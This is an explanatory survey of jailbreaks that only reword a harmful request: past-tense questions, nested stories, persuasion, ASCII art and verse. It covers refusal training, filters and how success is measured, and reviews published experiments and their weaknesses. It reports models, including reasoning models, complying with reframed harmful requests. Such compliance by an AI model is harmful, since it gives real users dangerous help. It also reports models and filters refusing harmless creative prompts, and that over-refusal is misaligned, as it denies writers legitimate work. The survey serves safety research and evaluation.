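# Jailbreaks by rewording: past-tense questions, nested fiction, persuasion and ASCII art

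## What a reworded jailbreak is and how models are trained to refuse

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give harmful help its developers trained it to refuse. Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each time computing how probable every possible next token is, given all the text so far. Users have shared jailbreaks on social media since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early systematic account of why jailbreaks work.

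Some jailbreaks only change the wording of a request. The user asks for the same thing in the past tense, inside a story, with a reason attached, or with the revealing word drawn in keyboard characters, and a model that refused the plain request answers the new one. A reformulation is a rewording or re-encoding of this kind, meant to keep the aim of the original request.

### How a model learns to refuse

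A model gets its general abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on instructions paired with good answers. This makes it a usable assistant but does not by itself teach it to refuse anything. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that several popular open models with only this instruction training complied with plainly malicious instructions.

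They also tried a cheap remedy, which is refusal training in its simplest form. They took 2,000 questions from a collection that hired testers had written to provoke harmful answers, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe responses (mostly refusals), and mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs into 20,000 ordinary instructions. Training on such pairs means adjusting the model so that the written response becomes more probable. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the response, the procedure minimizes

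−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

summed over the response and averaged over all the pairs. No term in this formula mentions harm. Whatever the model learns about which prompts call for a refusal, it has to pick up from the pairs.

Adding a few hundred refusals to the training mix, about 3% of the total, made Meta's LLaMA model substantially safer with no significant loss on standard benchmarks. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing the same work, gives the rule of thumb that making refusals about 5% of the training pairs is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of openly harmful prompts. But when Bianchi and colleagues added too many refusals, the models began to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds, that looked like harmful ones. This problem, called over-refusal, comes up with nearly every attempt to make models stricter.

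Developers usually follow the supervised stage with reinforcement learning from preferences. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers tried to draw harmful replies out of a model and marked the more harmful of two candidate responses. A second model, the preference model, learned to predict those choices, and its scores served as the reward for training the assistant. *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept the same structure but took the harmlessness labels from an AI system instead of crowdworkers. Meta trained *Llama 2* (2023) first on demonstrations of safe answers to adversarial prompts, then with a reward model devoted to safety, and then with context distillation, in which the model answers prompts that begin with a safety instruction and is afterwards trained on those answers with the instruction removed.

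Preference training covers more than imitation does because it grades the model's own responses. The prompts still come from a finite collection, so developers add known attacks to it, a practice called adversarial training. In 2024, the developers of the open model R2D2 trained it against the output of one attack algorithm, but it still complied when researchers put harmful requests in the past tense. By 2026, the attacks in the training data came largely from other models. OpenAI used automated attackers to train GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and tested it partly on prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents the high refusal rates on those prompts as a sign that the robustness generalizes.

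Older refusal training treated each prompt as either acceptable or not. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, which grades the answer instead. Each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, h × s. A plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it helps little. This encourages the model to give a partial, general answer where it would once have refused outright. Jailbreaks are therefore harder to measure, because whether the model refused is no longer a clear yes-or-no question.

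### Why a refusal has to cover wordings it never met

A harmful request can be phrased in unlimited ways, and a training set can include only a few of them. As Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) point out in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, refusal training therefore depends on the model generalizing from a few examples of each harmful behavior. Models often do generalize, and the paper cites studies in which preference training in English also made models safer in other languages, even though translation changes the text of a request more than most rewordings do.

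But the examples do not specify which of their features matter. Suppose a refusal example is a blunt present-tense demand for instructions. The model could learn to refuse because of what the person wants, the bluntness, or certain alarming words, and all of these may fit the training data equally well. Which one it learned affects its behavior only when somebody words the request differently. Yuan and colleagues show this effect of wording in o3, an OpenAI model with conventional refusal training. Two prompts asked for the same technical figures about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and flatly refused the one that opened by asking how to do it.

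Adding reworded examples to the training data can create the same problem again. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusing Intent, Not Form* that if role-play appears in the training data only around harmful requests, the model may learn to refuse role-play. Their own training set used 1,750 examples to cover just seven disguises, with each of 250 harmful requests written in all seven. Wei and colleagues offered two general explanations for the gaps that remain. Training to be helpful can outweigh training to refuse (competing objectives), and a model's abilities extend to kinds of input its refusal training never covered (mismatched generalization).

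### Filters outside the model

A refusal is text the model writes. Most large providers also run separate classifiers, usually smaller models, which score the conversation and can block it regardless of what the model would write. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first published version, with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples it generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

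When the prompt and the reply were checked separately, an attacker could evade the checks by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only beside the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored the reply together with the prompt while the model was still generating the reply. To save computation, the system first screened exchanges with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, and passed only suspicious ones to a stage that needed more computation. On production traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, against 0.38% for the earlier one. Because the probe uses the model's internals, it is not entirely separate from the model, but the decision to block still does not come from the model's reply.

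Filters sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes let harmful ones through, and providers choose which error they prefer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request must look clearly safe to get through. The post also acknowledges that users can jailbreak classifiers too, by prompting in unusual ways.

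A prompt that gets past the model may still be blocked by a filter, so a test through a public product measures the two together. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its GPT-6 Astra system card without the production safeguards, so those results measure the model alone. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) observe in *Breaking the Assumptions* that open-weight models run on people's own machines lack the moderation and abuse detection that providers build around hosted models. The remaining defenses are the model's training and whatever the operator has added.

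### What counts as a successful jailbreak

Andriushchenko and Flammarion state the attacker's problem in one line. Let R be a harmful request and LLM(P) the target model's answer to a prompt P. The attacker has to

find P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), R) = YES.

The judge is a person, a rule or another model that decides whether the answer fulfils R, the original request. In this formula, the judge never compares the answer with P, the text the model received. P can be any text. Experimenters use R word for word to get their baseline, but P can also be a paraphrase of R or look nothing like it.

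Wei and colleagues use a slightly different scheme, with three outcomes: the model refuses, it gives an on-topic response to the original request, or the case is unclear. Their example of an unclear case is a model that explains how to make a bath bomb when asked how to make a real bomb. A study that counts only refusals would score this answer as a successful attack, even though it is useless to the attacker. The non-refusal rate (the share of prompts the model does not decline) can therefore be well above the share of harmful answers. Judges also make mistakes when they score responses.

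The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. The gap between the two depends on the attempt budget, the number of tries an attack gets on each request. If every try had an independent 5% chance, then 20 tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real tries on one request are not independent, because some requests are easier to get answered than others, so the formula is only a rough guide. But it shows how a model that declines 19 times in 20 can still have a high attack success rate by the second measure. Andriushchenko and Flammarion allowed 20 reformulations per request and counted one unsafe reply as a success. OpenAI's tests with attackers that hold a conversation apply a similar rule, in which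 the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts.

Those conversational attacks are adaptive, meaning the attacker revises the prompt in response to the model's replies, whereas a static attack is fixed in advance. Static tests are easy to repeat on each new model, but the developer may have trained the model on the same prompts or similar ones, so a good score is weaker evidence that the model would resist a persistent attacker.

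### Framing, format and strings of gibberish

Framing attacks keep a request in ordinary language but change its setting, tense, genre or stated purpose. A mild example is a request for how to open someone else's lock. In the past tense, it becomes a question about how burglars got past such locks in some earlier period. A fictional version might ask for a scene in a novel where a thief's apprentice opens the lock. In a nested version, the apprentice tells a story of her own, and a character in that story opens it. Persuasion can leave the question unchanged and add reasons to answer it, such as a claim that the writer is a locksmith or that a neighbor has fallen ill behind the door. A request in verse is also a framing attack, since anyone can still read it.

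A format attack changes how the words are written. An ASCII art attack replaces the word "lock" with a picture of its letters made of keyboard characters, so the model must work out the word before it can answer. A cipher or computer encoding can turn the whole sentence into characters that a casual reader couldn't follow, but any person or model that can decode them can still read the question.

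Machine-optimized strings work differently from both. The request about the lock remains readable, but it is followed by apparent nonsense that a search algorithm has assembled to make a refusal less likely. The string contains no hidden message. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which R2D2's makers trained against. Its strings can often be detected by their high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, token by token, according to a language model. Pratap and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 90% of GCG strings exceed a perplexity of 1,000. The strings are also fragile. In published tests, random edits to a tenth of the characters cut GCG's success rate below 1%. Framing attacks have neither weakness, because they read like ordinary text and depend on the meaning of the whole prompt rather than on a suffix that could be deleted.

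*LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) uses much the same three groups: contextual framing, encoding and injected token strings. Other papers divide the attacks differently. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) groups rephrasing that preserves intent with misspellings and foreign scripts, because all of them move a request away from what safety training covered. Pratap and colleagues group PAIR, in which one model argues another into complying, with the optimized strings, although an argument in plain language is a framing attack by the definitions above. The split between framing and format is a convenience, and a single prompt can use both.

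All of these experiments assume that the new wording keeps the intent of the old one. But a historian who asks the past-tense question about locks might want only an account of which designs failed and when. The novelist may want suspense rather than a method that works. If the neighbor really is ill, the sender isn't making the request the experimenter had in mind. The judge still grades the answer against R, which comes from the experimenter's list, regardless of what an ordinary sender of P would have wanted.

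## Experiments that change the tense of a request

Changing the tense is one of the smallest rewordings anyone has tested, since it adds no story, argument or code to the request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, of EPFL in Switzerland, ran the original experiment in 2024, and most of what is known about the past tense still comes from their paper. Every model they tested is now more than two years old, so the success rates are only of historical interest. The design still matters because later work borrowed from it and the controls are more informative than the headline figure.

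The idea had a precursor in Crescendo, an attack that leads up to a harmful question through several harmless ones. Some Crescendo conversations ended with a question in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a past-tense question often worked without the earlier ones.

### The 2024 experiment

The researchers took 100 harmful requests in ten categories, such as fraud, malware and harassment, from JailbreakBench, a public test collection. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, rewrote each request as a question about the past, up to 20 times. GPT-4 was the main judge. The researchers also used Meta's Llama-3 70B and a simple rule-based judge to make sure the result did not depend on the choice of judge.

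The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of the 100 requests on which the attack worked at least once, as judged by GPT-4. The last two models came out after the others and are discussed separately below.

| Target model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
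| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

The success rate on GPT-4o was lower with the other two judges (65% and 73%), but with all three, every model gave harmful help on more past-tense requests than direct ones.

Part of the rise to 88% on GPT-4o comes from repeated tries rather than the change of tense. A fairer comparison uses only the first rewording. Written automatically by a weaker model, it worked on 57% of the requests, while asking directly worked on 1%. Further tries added 31 points, and for many of the models the gains had begun to level off after about ten. Twelve requests failed on all 20 tries. In a separate run on 50 requests from an older collection, with 100 tries each, every request succeeded at least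 once.

The table is a poor guide to which developer did the best job. Llama-3 8B has the lowest past-tense figure, but it was the only model run with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) telling it to avoid harmful answers. The others used their default prompts. R2D2 has the highest figure, but it had already complied with 23% of the direct requests.

GPT-4o resisted the well-known GCG attack better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but was more vulnerable to past-tense questions, a much simpler attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested both OpenAI models with GCG's nonsense strings, which other researchers had optimized on a different model. With Llama-3 70B as judge, the strings worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Past-tense questions also worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on 65% of requests to GPT-4o.

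### The future tense as a control

Besides changing the tense, the rewording turned commands into questions, and it asked what people in general had done instead of asking the model to do something for the user. The attack also had 20 chances to find a phrasing that worked. Any of these differences might have reduced refusals even without the past tense.

The researchers repeated the experiment with questions about the future to test whether the past tense in particular mattered. Future-tense questions succeeded less often, with a rate of 61% on GPT-4o, compared with 88% for the past tense, and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 53%. With GPT-4 as judge, the past tense had the higher success rate on all ten models. Under both other judges, the future tense had the higher rate on R2D2 but on no other model.

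So the past tense does add something, but the future tense also did far better than direct requests on almost every model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the clear exception. On GPT-4o, the past tense beat the direct request by 87 points and the future tense beat it by 60. Much of the effect on that model therefore did not need the past tense, and may have come from the question form, the move away from the user's own plans or the repeated tries. We cannot tell these possibilities apart because the experiment lacked an obvious control, a paraphrase in the present tense, such as a question about how burglars open locks today.

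Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two hypotheses for why past-tense requests bypass refusals more often than future-tense ones. The examples that taught models to refuse may have included more harmful requests about the future or about hypothetical events than about the past. Models may also treat a question about the future as a sign that the user is planning something, and a question about the past as an interest in history.

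The experiment does not show which explanation is right. The gap ranged from 4 points on R2D2 and 15 on Gemma-2 9B to 48 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 49 on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Differences in training data could easily produce that spread, but so could differences in how readily each model gives a questioner the benefit of the doubt. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense refusals almost eliminated the attack. This fits the training-data hypothesis, but the same examples could also have made the model less likely to give historical questions the benefit of the doubt.

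The charitable interpretation has some basis, because people who ask how something happened are probably less likely, on average, to be planning it than people who ask for instructions. But the answer can contain the same instructions in either case.

### Which requests got through

For most models, the past tense worked almost every time on requests about hacking, fraud, economic harm and government decisions. It worked less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. The 100 requests covered ten categories, so each category's rate is based on only about ten requests, but the pattern recurred across models.

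The researchers' likely explanation is that a request for abusive or explicit text contains alarming words in any tense, which may be enough to trigger a refusal, whereas a question about how a fraud worked can contain no such words. They also noticed that the attack tended to fail on very specific tasks, such as writing a poem glorifying a particular event, and to succeed when the request called for generic knowledge.

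That second observation suggests another reason for the category pattern. A request about hacking usually asks for knowledge, and the past-tense version asks for much the same knowledge. Requests for harassment or disinformation often ask for a piece of writing. For example, a request for an insulting birthday card becomes a question about how people used to write such cards, and a good answer describes the jokes without producing a card. A judge who compares that answer with the original request should mark it as a failure, even though the model did not refuse. The breakdown by category counts only successes, so it does not separate refusals of this kind of request from answers that did not provide the writing originally requested.

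### Models that reason before answering

OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024, write a long chain of reasoning about how to handle a request before answering it, and OpenAI trained them to apply its usage policies in that reasoning. The past-tense attack still succeeded on 78% of requests to o1-preview and 84% of requests to o1-mini, with GPT-4 as judge.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed a recurring pattern in the summaries of the models' reasoning during successful attacks. The summary described the request as one that might be harmful, then treated it as a historical matter, and the model answered. In these cases the model detected the danger despite the rewording, but answered because of the historical setting. This favors the hypothesis about interpretation over the idea that the model had simply never encountered such a request. The evidence is fairly thin,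 though, because the researchers don't report how often the pattern occurred and could see only summaries, which may omit or smooth over parts of the reasoning.

The answers were less useful than the success rates suggest. When the original request was to write an article, an o1 model given the past-tense version might offer general advice on writing such articles. When the request was for a recipe, the answer sometimes lacked detail. The researchers concede that not every answer counted as a success would meet OpenAI's definition of a jailbreak. With Llama-3 70B as judge, the success rate for both models was 50%. The researchers think the reasoning made the o1 models' answers less informative but did not make the models refuse much more often.

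OpenAI had also placed input filters in front of the o1 models, even for developers using the API. On average, the filters blocked 78% of the direct requests and 27% of the past-tense ones, so they partly explain the low success rate of direct requests to o1. The filters had the same weakness as the models, even though the researchers had no access to the filters and had not tried to design prompts against them. This weakness is evidently not limited to the refusal training of chat models.

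### The 2026 extension to image models

Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, tested the same idea, under the name PAST2HARM, on three image generators: OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana Pro and Stable Diffusion XL, an older open model with weaker safeguards. The 100 harmful requests again came from JailbreakBench, and GPT-4o judged the images.

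With up to eight steps per request, past-tense rewording succeeded on 71% of requests to Stable Diffusion XL, 57% to Nano Banana Pro and 41% to GPT-Image-2. An adaptive version raised these rates to 88%, 69% and 56%. The future tense did worse than the past tense, at 40%, 30% and 20%, as it had two years earlier in a different kind of model.

Mukhopadhyay also ran a comparison that the 2024 study lacked, though only on Stable Diffusion XL. With the same adaptive procedure and budget, the attack succeeded on 31% of requests without rewording, 62% when a mechanical rule swapped the verbs, and 88% when GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the whole request fluently. Using GPT-4o for the rewriting gave 87%. In a related test, changing only the tense succeeded on 71% of requests, and adding progressively more historical context raised the rate to 88%.

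On these figures, swapping the verbs accounts for 31 of the 57 points that a fluent rewording added. The rest came from phrasing the request as something a person might naturally ask about history. "The past tense" therefore describes the attack only loosely, and a defense that looked only for past-tense verbs would address only part of what makes the attack work.

The choice of model limits how far this result applies to chat assistants. According to Mukhopadhyay, the main safeguard on Stable Diffusion XL is a classifier that checks the finished picture, not the prompt, so rewording a prompt can get past it only by changing the picture. The fluent prompts may therefore have worked better partly because they described scenes the model could draw, which has little to do with refusal. Repeating the comparison on GPT-Image-2, where OpenAI screens both the prompt and the picture, would be more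 informative.

Hacking, one of the easiest categories to jailbreak in the text experiment, had the lowest success rate on all three image models, while violence and sexual content were among the highest. A violent picture is harmful in itself, but knowledge about hacking is hard to convey in a picture. The pictures for hacking requests were typically flowcharts, some of them informative but less detailed than a text answer can be.

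After a model had complied once, the adaptive attack escalated to requests for more extreme versions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average severity of the pictures rose from 0.41 at the first turn to 0.71 at the sixth, then fell to 0.56 by the tenth as the attack began to drift from its original aim. One campaign that began by mocking overweight people ended up promoting self-acceptance.

These numbers need more caution than those of the 2024 study. The paper's abstract gives success rates of 100%, 83% and 67% for the adaptive attack, while the detailed results give 88%, 69% and 56%, and nothing in the paper explains the difference. The 71% success rate listed for Stable Diffusion XL on hacking requests is also a problem, because the benchmark contains nine such requests and no whole number of successes out of nine gives 71%. The ranking of past over future held for every model and every budget,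 so it is probably safer to rely on than any single percentage.

GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the rewordings in both studies. In the image study, two people compared all 100 with the original requests to see whether the harmful intent had survived, and Mukhopadhyay had 14 revised. Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe no such review in the older experiment, so some of their past-tense questions had probably drifted from the original requests too. Their judges were supposed to catch the resulting off-target answers, which made the results depend heavily on the judges' accuracy.

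### The lack of a direct retest on newer text models

No published study appears to have repeated the 2024 experiment on the text models of 2025 and 2026. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a retest. It ran the past-tense attack and ten others against four Llama models and eight GPT models. Its version of the attack was weaker in one respect, because it used one prompt for each of 60 harmful questions instead of allowing 20 fresh tries. It also had a stricter standard for success, since an answer had to show a grasp of the harmful intent and completely satisfy the original question.

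Across the 11 attacks, success rates were lower on newer models, most clearly within a single model family. Huang and colleagues also found that some attacks did much worse than their inventors had reported. These attacks typically restate a request, break it up or revise it repeatedly. The request's meaning can drift as a result, so that the model answers a different question from the one the attacker intended. A past-tense question is also a restatement. The finding concerns a group of attacks and does not by itself show how much of the original 88% was due to drift, but it is a reason to suspect that the figure was too high.

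In a larger test from October 2026, Maple, Yucel and colleagues applied a dozen known jailbreaks to eight open-weight models (*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). They keep the list of attacks secret, partly to stop developers from tuning their models to it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes a change of tense.

A retest today would also be harder to interpret than the original. Andriushchenko and Flammarion published their code and rewordings, and developers have had two years to add past-tense refusals to their training data. If a current model refused all of the old questions, it might have learned to judge requests by their content or only to refuse this one wording, much as GPT-4o resisted the GCG strings but remained vulnerable to past-tense requests. Telling these apart would require testing the model with an equally simple rewording that no one had published.

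## Experiments with fiction, nested stories and verse

Fiction changes what the user appears to want as well as the wording, whereas a request in the past tense is still a plain question. A story can need much of the same material as a set of instructions without anyone meaning to act on it. Crime novels often include burglaries, forgeries and frauds, and a novelist may legitimately ask for help writing about them.

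A novelist usually needs less working detail than someone who wants instructions. A scene in which a burglar opens a lock needs her nerves, a noise on the stairs and perhaps the name of a tool, and it works just as well if the method would fail on a real door. A model can therefore often write the scene without the method, whether or not the user is a novelist. This approach fails when a writer insists on technical accuracy, because the writer then wants the same text as someone seeking instructions.

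Refusing all such requests makes AI tools less useful to writers. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, Anthropic's Fable 5 rejected four harmless creative prompts as forbidden cybersecurity content, and rejected them again on a retry. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 would not draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. The testers blame the companies' safety filters. Anthropic chose a strict setting for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, so it may have knowingly accepted refusals like these.

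### Stories whose characters tell stories

*DeepInception* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses fiction as a general-purpose attack. Its prompt asks for a story whose characters invent further stories, several levels deep, and makes the harmful request part of the plot. The attack is static, meaning the same prompt can be used for any request. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals or a second model to refine the wording.

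Li and colleagues took the idea from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants, acting as teachers, to punish a learner's mistakes with electric shocks. About 65% were willing to give shocks they believed could be dangerous. Li and colleagues compare the user to the experimenter, the model to the teacher and the story to the learner. They argue that a model led step by step into a story becomes less aware of what it is producing, which they call hypnosis. But the prompt contains no authority figure, and none of the experiments varies how much authority the user has. The experiments test how a prompt's structure affects the answer, so their results don't depend on whether the analogy is right.

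The paper also puts the argument as a formula. Let X be the harmful request, X′ the story instructions around it, H′ the story the model writes and H the harmful content. Then

p(H, H′ | X, X′) = p(H | H′, X, X′) × p(H′ | X, X′).

This is a rule of probability and holds for any text. The substantive claim is that the first factor on the right is large, meaning that harmful content becomes a likely continuation once the model has begun the story. To test this, Li and colleagues took harmful answers that another attack had drawn from a different model and measured how improbable they were under Llama-2 after various openings. The answers were less improbable after a nested story than after Llama-2's replies to a direct request or to a persuasion attack. However, the replies to direct requests all had the lowest possible harm score, as did most replies to the persuasion attack, so many of them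 were presumably refusals, which harmful instructions are unlikely to follow. The test shows that it matters whether the model has started to comply, but provides little evidence about nesting in particular.

The ablations (experiments that remove or vary one part of the prompt at a time) give more direct evidence about nesting. The bare request and a simple one-level story did worst, prompts with added layers did better, and the full nested version did best. But the full version also asked for practical detail more explicitly than the cut-down versions did, so some of its advantage may not come from depth. Going from one layer to several made the answers more harmful, although with too many layers they sometimes strayed from the original aim. The researchers compared story settings on two models, GPT-3.5 and the open model Vicuna, and a different setting worked best on each. They suspect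 that this reflects the text each model saw in pretraining, but they did not test that.

### Stories that carry nothing useful

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the model declined or changed the subject, 2 means it gave a warning or unobjectionable generalities, and 5 means it fully complied. The paper reports the averages as percentages, apparently of the maximum score, so a model that refused everything would still get 20%. On this reading, GPT-4's 41.6% is an average score of about 2.1, while Vicuna, a much weaker model, averaged about 3.6.

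Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), who developed the ASCII art attack ArtPrompt, independently retested DeepInception as one of the attacks they compared with their own. They used 50 requests from AdvBench, a collection Li and colleagues had also used, and reported three figures for each model: the non-refusal rate (measured with a keyword rule), the average harm score, and the share of answers that scored 5. The table shows their results beside the original averages, converted to the same scale.

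| Target model | Original average harm (1–5) | Retest: not refused | Retest: average harm (1–5) | Retest: top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.8 | 100% | 2.9 | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 | 100% | 1.3 | 0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 2.1 | 100% | 2.4 | 14% |
| Gemini Pro | – | 100% | 4.3 | 78% |
| Claude 2 | – | 0% | 1.0 | 0% |

Jiang and colleagues' averages for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 are slightly higher than the original ones, which suggests that they ran the attack fairly even though they had a reason to want their rivals to look weak.

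GPT-4 never refused and never gave a fully harmful answer. Its average score was 1.3 on a scale that starts at 1, so at least 35 of its 50 replies must have received the lowest score. It evidently wrote the stories but left out the harmful instructions. A study that counted only refusals would have rated the attack as completely successful on both GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, even though more than three quarters of Gemini Pro's answers received the highest harm score and none of GPT-4's did. Models therefore differ greatly in whether they give away anything useful when they go along with a story.

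*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes replies that open with a refusal and then supply the harmful content anyway, for example as a list of tactics to watch out for.

Other results in the original paper also suggest that the nested story is weak by itself. On JailbreakBench, the collection later used in the past-tense experiments, it averaged about 1.1 on all five models tested, barely above the minimum score. These included GPT-3.5, on which it had averaged 2.8 with AdvBench. Follow-up questions made the attack more effective. In a separate test on GPT-4, three questions about what the characters were doing raised the average from 1.2 to about 2.7. An automated version, in which a second model asked the follow-up questions, averaged 2.1 on GPT-4 and 2.9 on GPT-4o on JailbreakBench. A conversation can therefore turn harmful after a harmless first story,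 and one-prompt tests miss this.

Li and colleagues also claim that a model stays "hypnotized" after the story and will then answer new harmful requests made directly. Their figures support this for only one model, Falcon. On the other four, average harm fell substantially once the direct requests began.

Two simple defenses reduced the attack's success on GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-2 to the lowest possible level or close to it. One adds a reminder to behave responsibly, and the other shows the model examples of refusals. The refusal examples also made models decline ordinary requests for stories. Neither defense worked on GPT-3.5.

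DeepInception prompts still appear in safety tests. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) includes one from a public attack collection and a reply that offers to help with the creative writing while addressing the security risks. This reply is close to what a novelist would want, as long as the story that follows contains no working method.

### Harmful requests in verse

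Verse need not tell a story or give the user a reason for asking, so if it still gets past refusal training, literary form may matter even without a fictional purpose. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested this on 25 models from nine providers in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. Most of the researchers belong to Icaro Lab, a group in Rome that works on AI and the humanities.

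The researchers ran two experiments. In one, they wrote 20 poems themselves, in English and Italian, each containing a harmful request about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or AI systems escaping control. In the other, they used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to turn 1,200 English prompts from AILuminate, a standard safety benchmark, into verse, and compared the answers with those to the original prose. They tried each prompt only once, so the attack success rate here is the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer on that single try. This is a stricter test than the past-tense one, which allowed 20 tries.

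The table shows the results by provider. The last column averages the published figures for each provider's models.

| Provider | Benchmark in prose | Benchmark in verse | Hand-written poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% | 92% |
| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% | 87% |
| Google | 9% | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen | 6% | 62% | 80% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% | 75% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% | 70% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% | 40% |
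| OpenAI | 2% | 9% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% | 30% |
| All 25 models | 8% | 43% | 62% |

Verse raised success rates about fivefold across all 25 models, which is a large increase. The abstract's figure of "up to 18 times" fits only Qwen3 Max, which went from 2.9% to 55.4%. The word "universal" in the paper's title is also too strong, because Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to a smaller share of prompts in verse (0.6%) than in prose (2.3%), and GPT-5 nano gave none to the hand-written poems.

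Results varied widely between providers. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems, while GPT-5, another leading model of the time, did so for two. OpenAI's average of 26% comes mostly from its two open-weight models, which gave unsafe answers to 50% and 65% of the poems. These companies all train on broadly similar text, so the gap probably has more to do with their safety work than with how language models in general process poetry.

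Within the GPT-5 family, the smaller models resisted verse better. On the converted benchmark, attacks succeeded 6.1% of the time against GPT-5, 3.7% against GPT-5 mini and 1.5% against GPT-5 nano. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to work out the request behind a metaphor, or may refuse when an input looks odd. The pattern hardly appears in Google's models, where the rates were all between 65% and 67%.

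Among the benchmark's subjects, privacy had the largest rise (45 points) and sexual content the smallest (25 points). Sexual content was also one of the harder categories for past-tense questions, and its alarming vocabulary may explain the small rise here too.

### Doubts about the size of the effect

The 62% for hand-written poems has no prose baseline. Bisconti and colleagues planned to compare matched prose and verse, but they published only the verse results for these 20 requests. These requests may have been easier to get answered in any form than the benchmark's, so the gap between 62% and 43% doesn't show that people write better attacks than DeepSeek-R1. eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* quotes the lead author as saying that he and five colleagues worked on the poems, and that the results might be understated "because we are bad poets."

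The researchers also withheld the poems as too dangerous to publish and released only a harmless sample about baking a cake. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means that outsiders cannot check whether a poem makes the same request as the original prompt. A vague poem might get a harmless answer, and a poem that requests more detail than the original could get a more harmful answer for reasons that have little to do with verse.

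Gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking judged the answers by majority vote. All three were also among the models under test, and DeepSeek-R1 had written the verse. People checked 600 of roughly 60,000 answers, and the paper reports strong agreement without giving a figure. The definition of "unsafe" was broad, covering instructions and technical details but also any compliant engagement with a harmful request. GPT-4's harmless nested stories might well have counted as unsafe under that definition, so the poetry figures are not comparable with Jiang and colleagues' share of top scores.

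Bisconti and colleagues nevertheless call their rates a likely lower bound, because their judges found 8% of the prose answers unsafe, while AILuminate's own evaluation had found 20%. This is weak support, since the two evaluations used different judging systems. In the same passage, they also cite evidence that model judges tend to call too many answers harmful, which suggests the rates could instead be too high. The comparison of prose with verse is more reliable than the absolute rates because the same judges scored both, although they may make more mistakes on answers to poems.

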